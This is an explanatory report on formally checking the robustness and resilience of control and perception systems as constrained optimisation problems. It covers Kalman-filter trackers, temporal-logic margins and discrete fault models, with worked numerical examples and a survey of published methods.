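# Checking robustness and resilience by constrained optimisation over a system model

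## What a robustness or resilience check asks of a system

A robustness check tests whether a system keeps doing its job while something disturbs it, and a resilience check tests whether it recovers afterwards. Engineers usually run both on a mathematical model of the system because they can't test a real car or aircraft under every disturbance it might meet. The subject grew out of control engineering and formal verification (the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines). It has become harder now that neural networks process data from so many sensors.

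A typical system of this kind works in a loop. A camera takes a picture several times a second, and a neural network turns each picture into a reading, such as the position of the car ahead. Readings are noisy and some are wrong, so a filter combines each new reading with earlier ones. A controller then uses the filter's estimate to brake or steer, which changes what the camera captures next. Some systems have no filter, and the network's output drives the controls directly. Others have no controller and only keep an estimate up to date. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses one of these, an aerial vehicle tracker, as its case study.

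### The system model and its disturbances

The state of a system is the list of numbers that matter for what happens next, for instance a car's position and speed. A system model is a rule that produces the next state from the present one, together with a description of the sensor and of the filter or controller. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of such a model as

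$$s_{\text{next}} = s + \big(F(s) + B\,u(h(s,\xi)) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

Here $F$ is the motion the system would have without control. The sensor $h$ turns the state $s$ and outside conditions $\xi$, such as the lighting, into an image. The neural network $u$ turns the image into an action, and $B$ converts the action into motion. The term $\epsilon$ is a disturbance of the motion itself, and $\delta$ is the length of a time step.

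A perturbation is any change to the input, the sensor reading or the dynamics that the check allows an adversary or the environment to make. Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers*, sort perturbations by origin into natural failures such as bugs and ageing parts, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the physical world. The origin makes little difference to the mathematics, but the analyst has to state exactly which changes are allowed, because the result covers only those.

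Running the model without the perturbation produces a sequence of states called the nominal path, and running it with the perturbation produces the attacked path. The deviation is the distance between the two paths at one time step or, where an author says so, the sum of those distances. A property is the statement being tested. It may set a tolerance, which is the deviation beyond which the system counts as failed, or it may concern the states directly. For example, Akinwande and colleagues require every path to reach a goal set and avoid an unsafe set. The check proves results about the model, and Akinwande and colleagues point out that the guarantee carries over to the real system only as far as the model is faithful.

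### The Kalman filter

The most common filter in these systems is the Kalman filter. From each step to the next, it carries an estimate of the state and a covariance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The covariance is a matrix when there are several state variables and reduces to a variance, the square of the standard deviation, when there is only one.

Each step has two halves. In the predict half, the filter moves the estimate forward according to the motion model and increases the variance, since the motion model is imperfect. In the update half, it compares the new reading with the prediction and shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference. That fraction is the gain $K$. If the predicted variance is $P$ and the variance of the sensor's errors is $R$, then

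$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{reading} - \text{prediction}), \qquad \text{new variance} = (1-K)\,P$$

The tracker of Huang and colleagues starts with a position variance of 30² = 900 and assumes a measurement variance of 5² = 25. For a parked car on a line, ignoring velocity, these values give a first gain of 900/925, or 0.97. If the prediction is 100 pixels and the first reading is 112, the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading, to 111.7, and the variance falls from 900 to 24.3. If every later prediction adds 9 to the variance (a value chosen for this example), the second gain is 0.57, and after some more steps the gain settles at about 0.45.

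The readings appear nowhere in the formula for $K$. A wildly false reading therefore gets the same weight as a good one, and the filter's protection lies in the weight being less than one. Suppose the filter has settled on the car's true position, 100, and the network reports 120 instead. Leaving out the noise, the deviation in pixels develops like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
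| One false reading, then true ones | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A false reading at every step | 8.9 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 19.0 |

A single 20-pixel error shifts the estimate by at most 8.9 pixels, and the effect fades, but if the error repeats, the estimate ends up off by almost the full 20 pixels.

### Robustness and resilience

Suppose the tolerance in this example is 5 pixels. One false reading pushes the deviation to 8.9, so the filter is not robust against it. One step later the deviation is back under 5 and still shrinking, so the filter is resilient. Huang and colleagues show a track in which the deviation stays below the limit at every step but is growing when the track ends, and they count that track as robust but not resilient.

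A filter recovers almost automatically as long as it keeps receiving true readings of the right car. It may not recover if its estimate influences which reading it receives next. A tracker usually sees several vehicles and takes the detection nearest to its prediction. If a second car is parked at 130, then after two false readings of 120 the estimate is 113.9, which is still nearer to the true car, and the track returns to it. After three false readings the estimate is 116.6, which is nearer to the second car. The tracker then follows that car, and the deviation climbs towards 30 even though every reading it now receives is accurate.

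Most authors who distinguish robustness from resilience associate resilience with recovery. Huang and colleagues define robustness as the consistent delivery of the expected function under disturbances to the input, and resilience as the ability to keep operating, perhaps with reduced function, and recover. Chaterji and colleagues require a resilient system to "bounce back to a functional state", and *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2025) lists quick restoration of function among its goals, along with long-term adaptation. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) goes further and treats resilience as a learning process that must bring losses back down whenever they exceed a threshold. The distinction applies only to systems that run over time. Huang and colleagues find that their two definitions coincide for a network that maps one image to one answer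 and stops.

Papers define these terms differently, though, so it helps to check each paper's definitions before comparing results. *Graph Analytics for Cyber-Physical System Resilience Quantification* (2025) notes that resilience has many definitions across fields. In *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022), it means withstanding an attack, which is closer to what this report calls robustness. The meaning of "robustness" also varies. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019), it means that a filter's error changes little when the assumed sensor noise is wrong. A Stanford AI Lab overview of black-box safety validation uses it for how close a path comes to violating a specification. Huang and colleagues note that in software engineering it traditionally refers to correct behaviour on invalid inputs.

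### Why testing the network alone is not enough

Counting how often a perturbation causes errors in the neural network alone is much simpler than testing the whole system, but it predicts the system's behaviour badly. The count can either overestimate or underestimate how well the system withstands perturbations.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether printed patches that hide a stop sign from an object detector also make a car run the sign. They recorded how often each patch worked at each distance on a real road, then fed those rates into a driving simulator with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner and a controller behind the detector. The most effective patch fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but none of the patches made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The patches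 worked mostly at long range, and the tracker had picked up the sign by the time the car had to start braking. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign the detector still found it 90.4% of the time with one of the patches in place.

The same experiment also shows that the safety margin came partly from how people had designed the attacks. Wang and colleagues designed a patch to account for the tracker and the braking distance, and concentrated its effect on the distances that matter. Against one detector, the overall fooling rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 35 miles per hour went from none to all ten runs. A ranking by fooling rate would put this patch below the one that scored 71.2% and caused no violations, although the comparison is rough because the detectors differ.

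This is partly because trackers drop an object only after it has been missing for several frames in a row. *ControlLoc* (2024) states that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that such attacks succeed at most 25% of the time when they have three frames, while an attack that also targets the tracking stage succeeds nearly 100% of the time.

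Many trackers also have a gate, which discards any reading too far from the prediction. In the parked-car example, a gate of two standard deviations initially extends 13.4 pixels from the prediction, so it would discard the false reading of 120. But the tracker skips an update whenever it discards a reading, so the variance keeps growing and the gate widens. If the network keeps reporting 120, the gate rejects seven readings and admits the eighth. By then the gain is 0.77, so the eighth reading moves the estimate by 15 pixels in a single update.

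Persistent errors can therefore defeat a filter that tolerates single errors. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) perturbed 300 consecutive frames in a driving simulator, attacking only the detector. The trackers were largely unaffected in the early frames. Over the whole run, however, a standard tracking score that combines detection accuracy with consistent identification of each vehicle fell from 53–56% to 15–17% for the weaker of two detectors. This need not contradict the 98% figure from *ControlLoc*, since Wu and colleagues fed the tracker many spurious boxes and did not try to hide one particular object. They also measured tracking quality and did not test whether a car would have crashed.

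With a controller in the loop, the error may not show in the estimate. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* constructs a sequence of false readings that keeps the estimate close to its attack-free value while the true state drifts arbitrarily far.

### One optimum in place of infinitely many trials

A check on the whole system cannot try every allowed perturbation, because there are usually infinitely many. A reading or a pixel, for example, can change by any amount within a range.

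The analyst can search for the smallest perturbation that makes the system fail, instead of testing perturbations one by one. The size of that perturbation, in whatever measure the analyst has chosen, is the minimum failure cost. If it is larger than the budget, which is the largest attack cost allowed, then no perturbation within the budget can make the system fail.

For the settled filter with one altered reading, this takes one line of arithmetic. An error of $a$ pixels in the reading produces a deviation of at most $0.446\,|a|$, and this maximum exceeds the 5-pixel tolerance when $|a|$ exceeds 11.2. The filter is therefore robust if the adversary can shift the reading by up to 10 pixels, but not if the limit is 12, and the same comparison with 11.2 gives the verdict for any other limit. Huang and colleagues state their whole method in this form. They find the optimum and compare it with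 a threshold, and the property holds if the optimum is larger. One can also fix the adversary's limit and maximise the deviation. With a limit of 10 pixels, the worst-case deviation is 4.5, which gives the same verdict.

In realistic models, nobody can read the minimum off a formula, so it matters how a number was obtained. In the example of the two parked cars, the adversary can shift any reading of the true car by up to 20 pixels, and the attack cost is the number of readings altered. Three readings of 120 in a row send the tracker to the wrong car permanently, so the minimum cost of a failure is 3 or less. Two readings of 120 were not enough, but that does not prove that the minimum is exactly 3.

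The answer is 2. Reporting 120 first moves the estimate to 108.9. Reporting 80 next puts the false detection 28.9 pixels from the prediction, while the neighbour is only 21.1 pixels away. The tracker therefore takes the neighbour, the estimate moves to 118.3, and the true car never becomes the nearer one again. The second report is not an obvious choice because it pushes the reading away from the neighbour.

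A single altered reading cannot make the tracker switch to the neighbouring car. The altered reading lies at most 20 pixels from the prediction and the neighbour lies 30 away, so the tracker takes the altered reading and the estimate moves by at most 8.9 pixels. After that, the true car is always nearer than the neighbour, and the deviation shrinks at every step. This argument covers every possible value of the reading, which more trials could not do, and so proves that at least two altered readings are needed.

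Finding a failure gives an upper bound on the minimum failure cost, since the minimum cannot exceed the cost of a failure that actually happened. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below that cost causes a failure, and verification researchers call such a bound certified. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the search for failures falsification. If falsification finds no failure, it has not established a lower bound, however long it ran. The costs used as inputs to a calculation can also be upper bounds. Huang and colleagues measure the cost of hiding each detection by the perturbation that an attack algorithm found, which gives only an upper bound, and they acknowledge that a more advanced algorithm would measure this cost more accurately.

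When the budget lies between the two bounds, the check is still inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues report this third outcome explicitly. They divide the possible starting states of an emergency-braking car into cells and mark a cell falsified if simulation finds an unsafe path from it, verified if a proof shows that every path from it is safe, and unresolved otherwise. On the greyscale version of this problem, an earlier verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved, while their procedure leaves none unresolved. On the colour version, it resolves a little over 80% of the state space.

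## Writing the robustness check as an optimisation problem

Before anyone can compute a minimum failure cost, the analyst has to write the problem down. That means choosing what the adversary may change, how to measure the size of a change, what counts as failure and which quantity to optimise. The dynamics then enter as constraints, so that the search covers only paths the model can actually follow. Each choice affects the number that comes out, and a very small system is enough to show how much:

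$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + d(k), \qquad x(0) = 0$$

The state $x$ could be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. At each step the steering halves the distance and a gust of wind adds $d(k)$. The system fails if $x(3)$ is at least 1. Without wind, the car stays at 0. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$x(3) = 0.25\,d(0) + 0.5\,d(1) + d(2)$$

The oldest gust counts least, because the steering has already halved its effect twice.

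### What the adversary may change

In a camera-based system, letting the adversary change the pixels is closest to a real attack, but the constraints must then include the neural network, and every pixel adds a variable. Letting the adversary alter the readings directly removes the network from the problem. If the check allows every reading within 20 pixels of the true one, it covers all image changes that shift the reading by up to 20 pixels, along with some readings that no image would produce. A proof of robustness therefore holds for those image changes, but a failure found this way may be one that no image could cause. An additive disturbance such as $d(k)$ is the simplest choice and can represent wind, a slope or errors in the motion model.

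The result also depends on whether the perturbation may vary over time. Suppose the steering overshoots, so that the factor is −0.5 instead of 0.5 and $x(3) = 0.25\,d(0) - 0.5\,d(1) + d(2)$. Gusts of 0.571 that alternate in direction push the car to 1, while a constant wind needs a strength of 1.33 to do the same. An analyst who allowed only constant wind would overestimate the system's robustness by more than a factor of two.

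When the model is a Markov chain, the current state determines the probability of each possible next state, and the adversary changes those probabilities. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, distinguish adversaries who can only change the probabilities of existing transitions from those who can also add new transitions. One of their examples is a radio protocol in which a sender waits for a random time after a collision, transmits, and moves on once it receives an acknowledgement. An attacker who controls a sender can make it wait longer, which delays messages. An attacker who controls a receiver can send false acknowledgements, so that the sender skips the transmission and the message is lost. Engineers often estimate the probabilities by watching the system in normal operation, where senders never skip a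 transmission, so a check limited to existing transitions would miss this second, more damaging attack.

### Three forms of the problem

The least-cost form computes the minimum failure cost:

$$\min_{d}\ \text{cost}(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + d(k),\quad x(0)=0,\quad x(3) \ge 1$$

The worst-violation form fixes a budget $B$ and pushes the state as far towards failure as the budget allows:

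$$\max_{d}\ x(3) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + d(k),\quad x(0)=0,\quad \text{cost}(d) \le B$$

The yes-or-no form has no objective. The solver looks for any disturbance that satisfies all the constraints together:

$$\text{find } d \ \text{ with } \quad x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + d(k),\quad x(0)=0,\quad \text{cost}(d) \le B,\quad x(3) \ge 1$$

Let the cost be the peak disturbance, the largest $|d(k)|$. All three coefficients in the formula for $x(3)$ are positive, so the adversary does best with three gusts of the full size $B$, which give $x(3) = 1.75B$. The minimum failure cost is therefore 1/1.75, or about 0.571. With a budget of 0.4, the worst $x(3)$ is 0.7, so no failure exists within the budget and the margin is 0.3.

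Comparing one optimum with a threshold answers the other forms of the check. The minimum failure cost is 0.571, so no failure is possible within a budget of 0.4, and the worst $x(3)$ at that budget must be below 1. Yes-or-no checks can also bracket the minimum failure cost by bisection. If the analyst knows that the system is safe at 0.4 and fails at 0.8, a check at 0.6 finds a failure, checks at 0.5 and 0.55 find none, and a check at 0.575 finds one. After these four checks, the minimum failure cost is known to lie between 0.55 and 0.575. Bisection works because everything permitted under a smaller budget is also permitted under a larger one.

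The least-cost form is useful when nobody knows how strong the adversary will be, because the least cost of a failure determines whether the system can fail at any given budget. It doesn't measure how severe the failure can be. At a budget of 0.6 the system fails, but the worst $x(3)$ is only 1.05. The worst-violation form does measure severity, and its result at a budget of 0.4 rules out failure for every failure limit above 0.7, not just for 1. It also has a solution whenever the model is consistent, because a disturbance of zero fits any budget. The yes-or-no form gives the least information but can be the quickest to solve, since the solver may stop at the first failure it finds, whatever its severity or cost. Huang and colleagues use the least-cost form for their vehicle tracker, where the cost is the total change to the images and failure means that the total deviation over the track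 is too large.

Oakley and colleagues pose similar problems for Markov chains. Their budget limits how far any one transition probability may move, and they measure harm as the drop in the probability that the system works as intended. A designer might allow a certain drop, for instance because 90% of messages must arrive within 20 clock ticks. They show that finding the worst perturbation also gives the largest drop, and the system is robust if that drop is no greater than the allowed one. They call this largest drop the maximal loss for which the chain is robust, but by their definition it is the smallest such loss, because the chain is also robust for any larger allowed drop.

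Optimising over transition probabilities is harder than optimising over gusts. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so the objective is linear for a requirement about the next step and quadratic for one about the step after that. In general the objective is non-convex, and a solver can return a local optimum that is not the worst case. The effects of gusts only add up, so the state, like $x(3)$, is linear in them after any number of steps.

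For linear systems with a limit on the peak disturbance, there is an exact formula. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, study systems of the form $x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + d(k)$ and look for the largest peak disturbance under which a requirement still holds. They call this resilience, but recovery plays no part in the definition, so it is robustness in the sense used here. If the requirement is $g_i\,x(N) \le h_i$ for each row $i$ of a list of linear inequalities, and the undisturbed path meets it, their proof amounts to

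$$\varepsilon^* = \min_i \frac{h_i - g_i A^N x(0)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \lVert g_i A^j \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The numerator is the room that the undisturbed path leaves, and the denominator is the factor by which the dynamics amplify a disturbance. For the car this is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.571 again. In a two-dimensional example by Saoud and colleagues, one starting point leaves room of 0.316 after three steps, and the factor is 2.71. The result is 0.117, which matches the value they report. The theorem as printed, however, has the disturbance size on the wrong side of an inequality and gives the reciprocal, 1.75 for the car. The last line of the proof has it right.

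The starting state may also be uncertain. Suppose $x(0)$ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and contributes $0.125\,x(0)$ to $x(3)$. The minimum failure cost is then 0.643 at one end of the range and 0.5 at the other, so the answer for the whole range is the smaller value, 0.5. Saoud and colleagues prove that checking the corners of the starting set is enough if the system is linear and the requirement is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two satisfactory paths is also satisfactory.

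They also show that an analyst can check the parts of a requirement separately when all of them must hold. If the car has to stay below 1 at steps 1, 2 and 3, the peak disturbances needed to break each part are 1, 0.667 and 0.571, so the answer for the whole requirement is 0.571. This doesn't work for requirements joined by "or". In one of their examples, a state has to land in either of two boxes that share an edge, and the undisturbed path lands exactly on that edge. Each box alone has a value of 0, because the slightest disturbance can push the state out of it, but the two boxes together tolerate a disturbance of 0.5.

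### How the measure changes the worst disturbance

The peak is only one way to measure a disturbance. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the sum of squares, and the sum adds up the absolute sizes of the gusts. Each has a different minimum failure cost, and a different disturbance attains it:

| Measure | Minimum failure cost | Gusts $d(0), d(1), d(2)$ | Path $x(1), x(2), x(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
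| Peak | 0.571 | 0.571, 0.571, 0.571 | 0.571, 0.857, 1 |
| Euclidean | 0.873 | 0.190, 0.381, 0.762 | 0.190, 0.476, 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Under the peak measure, only the largest gust counts, so the adversary pushes at full strength at every step. Under the sum, a unit of wind counts the same at every step, so the adversary puts it all in the last step, where it has its full effect. The Euclidean measure penalises large gusts more than proportionally, so the smallest disturbance that causes failure spreads the wind over the steps in proportion to its effect, 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. If $c$ is the list of coefficients, the smallest disturbance that causes failure has size $1/\sum|c_k|$ under the peak measure, $1/\max|c_k|$ under the sum and $1/\sqrt{\sum c_k^2}$ under the Euclidean measure.

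The analyst must therefore name the measure for a budget to have a meaning. With a budget of 0.9, the system fails under the peak and Euclidean measures but not under the sum. The smallest disturbance that causes failure also matters to anyone designing a defence. An alarm that goes off at any gust above 0.7 would catch that disturbance under the Euclidean measure and the sum, but miss it under the peak measure. As the number of steps in the run grows, the size of the smallest disturbance needed to reach 1 at the last step falls towards 0.5 under the peak measure and stays at 1 under the sum.

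The right measure depends on what limits the disturbance. The peak suits a sensor with a guaranteed accuracy or a place with a known maximum wind speed. The sum suits an adversary with a limited total supply of a resource such as fuel. One can also count the steps at which the adversary acts, but the size of each action must then be limited too, because otherwise a single gust is always enough to cause a failure in this example. If no gust may exceed 0.6, the last gust alone can bring the car only to 0.6 and the last two only to 0.9, so a failure takes all three.

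### Margins from temporal logic

Real requirements are often more complicated than a limit on $x(3)$. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is normally just true or false of a path, so an optimiser cannot use it to measure how close the path is to a violation. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the signal drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise would cause a violation. They define the robustness degree of a signal that satisfies a formula as its distance from the nearest signal that violates it, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any one time.

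They estimate this distance by giving each part of the formula a number. A year later, Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the rules compactly. The statement $x < 1$ gets the value $1 - x$, which is positive when the statement is true and grows with the distance from the limit. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. "Always" amounts to "and" over all time steps and becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" becomes a maximum. With a constant gust of 0.4, the example gives:

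| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | |
| Always $x < 1$: value of $1 - x$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | minimum, 0.3 |
| Eventually $x \ge 0.5$: value of $x - 0.5$ | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | maximum, 0.2 |

The margin for both requirements together is 0.2, so any path that differs from this one by less than 0.2 at every step also satisfies both. The true distance to a violation may be larger, because the rules give only a lower bound. For example, every number satisfies "$x < 1$ or $x > 0.5$", so no change to the signal can violate it, but at $x = 0.75$ the rules give a margin of 0.25.

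The margin also ignores how long a signal satisfies a requirement. Donzé and Maler point out that a short spike scores as well under "eventually" as a long stretch at the same height. A path that reaches 0.7 only at the last step has the same margin of 0.2 as one that gets there at step 1 and stays, although a short delay would make the first path miss the deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore add a second measure for how far events can shift in time before the formula changes from true to false.

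A path's margin is how far the path can move before the system fails. It differs from the disturbance the system can bear, which also depends on how far the dynamics let a disturbance move the path. In the example, the undisturbed path stays at 0 and has a margin of 1, but gusts of 0.571 are enough to make the system fail. If each gust had only a tenth of its effect, the margin would still be 1, but the minimum failure cost would be 5.71. Saoud and colleagues likewise object that temporal-logic robustness leaves out the dynamics.

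The two can be used together once the analyst has worked out the effect of the disturbance. Fainekos and Pappas note that if disturbances keep every path within some distance of the nominal one, and the nominal margin is larger than that distance, then every path meets the requirement. With a peak budget of 0.4, the distance is 0.7 and the nominal margin is 1, so the system is safe. The analyst can also use the margin directly in the worst-violation form and search for the disturbance that makes it smallest. For "always $x < 1$" and a budget of 0.4, this gives the margin of 0.3 from the table. Even this margin is not the amount by which the disturbance can grow, since raising each gust by only 0.171, from 0.4 to 0.571, uses it up.

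### Changed transitions in discrete models

Many systems have no numerical state, so peaks and sums don't apply to them directly. A discrete model consists of a finite list of states, such as "idle" and "busy", and a list of transitions, each labelled with an action. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines a perturbation as a set of extra transitions in the model of the environment. The controller tolerates the set if no path leads to an error state after those transitions are added. The paper considers only additions because its requirements are safety properties, which forbid certain events, and removing transitions from a safe system can't create a forbidden event. Removing transitions could, however, violate a requirement to reach a goal.

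Their measure of robustness is a list of the largest sets of added transitions that the controller tolerates, where "largest" means that no other tolerated set contains them. Transitions must be checked in combination, because two that are harmless alone can cause a failure together if one leads to a previously unreachable state and the other leads from there to an error. One could also compute a minimum failure cost, the fewest additions that cause a failure, but this number leaves out most of the information. Two controllers that each fail after one particular addition would both score 1, even if one tolerated far more of the other possible additions.

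Meira-Góes and colleagues use the lists to compare two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-25, whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses, and the Therac-20. A nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses enter, waits and fires the beam. A component called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. Both models meet this requirement as long as the nurse follows the prescribed steps, so ordinary verification finds no difference. But the Therac-25 tolerates strictly fewer deviations from those steps, and the difference reveals the software bug. Fixing the bug in the model makes the two machines equally robust.

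The difficulty is the number of sets. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturing cell with one machine and a one-part buffer. The cell has six states and three actions, so 108 transitions are conceivable. The model already contains seven of them, and the other 101 form 2¹⁰¹ different sets. Most of these sets make no physical sense because they include transitions such as an idle machine producing a part from nothing.

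Their method has a language model shorten the list first. The prompt contains the models of the plant, controller and safety property, the meaning of the states and actions, and the relevant physical laws in plain English. The language model proposes transitions that could result from realistic faults. A conventional program then checks every subset of the proposals against the safety property and keeps the largest tolerated ones. They tried this with two language models on the manufacturing cell, the Therac-25 and the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages over unreliable channels. Afterwards they judged by hand how many of the proposals were physically feasible:

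| | Manufacturing cell | Therac-25 | Message protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable transitions | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| GPT-5.2: proposed (feasible) | 18 (16) | 9 (6) | 16 (10) |
| GPT-5.2: largest tolerated sets | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: proposed (feasible) | 26 (14) | 21 (8) | 168 (60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: largest tolerated sets | no result in 24 hours | 2 | no result in 24 hours |
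| Proposed by both (feasible) | 14 (13) | 6 (5) | 5 (5) |

With GPT-5.2's proposals, the manufacturing controller tolerates 15 of the 18 transitions at once. It fails if a part stays in the buffer after a release attempt, because the controller then lets another part in and the buffer overflows. The Therac-25 tolerates seven of the nine, including a nurse pressing enter repeatedly. It fails when the nurse selects electron mode by mistake and then chooses again. Shih and colleagues link this failure to the fault behind the real accidents. The message protocol tolerates losses, duplicates and corrupted messages, as its designers intended.

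These conclusions resemble those of earlier analyses that didn't use a language model, but the guarantee covers only the transitions on the list. Any feasible transition missing from the list leaves a real fault unchecked, and the table suggests that this happens often. For the message protocol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 60 feasible transitions and only five of them were on GPT-5.2's list, so the completed check, which used GPT-5.2's list, left out at least 55. Claude Sonnet 4.5's list was too long to check, since every additional transition doubles the number of subsets. Infeasible proposals are less serious because they only add computing time or produce unrealistic failures, which an engineer can dismiss. The Therac-25 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the accidents are famous and the language model's proposal may have drawn on existing accounts of them.

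### Mistakes in the formulation

A solver can return the correct optimum of a badly written problem. One common mistake is to define failure by the sum of the deviations when the danger is a single large one. In the parked-car example, the deviations after a single false reading peak at 8.9 pixels, well above the tolerance of 5, but add up to only 18.8 over five steps. A steady deviation of 4 pixels stays within the tolerance but adds up to 20 over the same five steps. If the analyst defines failure as a total above 19, the check rejects the harmless path and accepts the one that exceeds the tolerance. The total also grows with the length of the run, so a limit chosen for five steps is far too strict for a run of fifty.

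Defining failure with a strict inequality can leave the optimisation problem without a minimum. Suppose failure means $x(3) > 1$ instead of $x(3) \ge 1$. Gusts of 1/1.75 bring the car to exactly 1, which is no longer a failure, but any slightly stronger gusts cause one. There are no weakest gusts that cause failure, because slightly weaker ones always do too. A solver may return 0.571 together with a path that doesn't fail.

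The same boundary affects results about the largest tolerable disturbance. Saoud and colleagues prove that a largest one exists when the dynamics are continuous and the requirement is closed, meaning that the limit of a sequence of satisfactory paths is also satisfactory. The requirement "$x(3) \le 1$" is closed, so the largest disturbance the system tolerates is $1/1.75 \approx 0.571$. If failure is instead defined as $x(3) \ge 1$, the same disturbance is the smallest that breaks the system, so the system is not robust for a budget of exactly $1/1.75$. It is safest to define failure with $\ge$ and to call the system robust only if the smallest disturbance that causes failure is strictly greater than the budget. Huang and colleagues define failure with a strict inequality, which does no harm because they pick the minimum from a finite list of paths.

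The set of failures may also be empty. By the usual convention, which Fainekos and Pappas state explicitly, the minimum is then plus infinity, so the system is robust at any budget. Software needs to follow this convention too. The published algorithm of Huang and colleagues initialises the optimum to 0 and changes it only when it finds a failing path. If no path fails, it returns 0, and comparing 0 with a positive threshold would label a perfectly robust system as not robust.

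The opposite error, in which a faulty constraint makes the set empty, is more dangerous. Suppose the analyst trusts the car model only for positions up to 0.9 and adds the constraint $|x(k)| \le 0.9$ at every step. No path can then reach 1, so the solver reports that the problem has no solution, and the analyst concludes that no wind of any strength can push the car off course. Checking that the undisturbed path satisfies the constraints would not reveal the mistake, since that path stays at 0. It helps to check whether the constraints also allow a known failure. Three gusts of 1 bring the car to 1.75, and if the constraints rule that path out, the empty set is not evidence of robustness.

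## Writing the resilience check as an optimisation problem

A robustness problem needs a limit that the system must not cross. A resilience problem also needs a deadline, since most well-designed systems eventually return to normal. Authors disagree about what to optimise. Some look for the smallest deviation from which a system fails to return. Others look for the strongest disturbance it can withstand, the time it needs to recover, or the number of disruptions it can absorb. These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

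### The smallest deviation that persists

Huang and colleagues let the adversary act from step $l$ to step $u$ and judge recovery at a later step $e$, the end of the run. If $D(k)$ is the deviation at step $k$, their resilience problem is

$$\min_{\text{attacked paths}}\ \max_{l \le k \le u} D(k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(e) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the recovery tolerance. The solver considers only the attacked paths that are still off course at the end, and picks the one with the lowest peak deviation during the attack. That peak is the minimum unrecovered deviation. Every path with a lower peak recovers in time, so the system counts as resilient if the optimum is larger than the analyst's threshold.

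The car from before follows $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + d(k)$, and its nominal path stays at 0. The wind blows for three steps and then stops, and the car has three calm steps to get back to less than 0.1 metres from the centre. Each calm step halves the deviation, so the final deviation is an eighth of the deviation when the wind stops. The car misses the tolerance if it is 0.8 metres or more from the centre when the wind stops, so the minimum unrecovered deviation is 0.8 metres.

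With the same car, wind and tolerance, but five calm steps instead of three, the answer rises from 0.8 to 3.2 metres. With ten calm steps it is 102.4 metres, which is well off the road. This car always comes back eventually, so the value grows without limit as the deadline moves out, and a published value means little without its deadline. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 raises the three-step answer from 0.8 to 1.6 metres, just as one more calm step would.

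The optimum guarantees that the car recovers from any peak below 0.8. It can still recover from a higher peak, but isn't guaranteed to. For example, a single gust of 2 at the start of the attack pushes the car 2 metres off, but it is back to 0.5 by the end of the attack and to 0.06 after three calm steps.

This problem does not include the attack cost. One gust of 0.8 at the last step of the attack gives a peak of 0.8, and so do three gusts of 0.457. If each gust had a tenth of its effect, the adversary would need ten times as much wind, but the answer would still be 0.8. The definition therefore measures damage rather than effort. To measure effort, an analyst can keep the recovery constraint and minimise the attack cost instead. Under the peak measure, the least disturbance that prevents recovery is 0.457, or 4.57 if gusts have a tenth of the effect.

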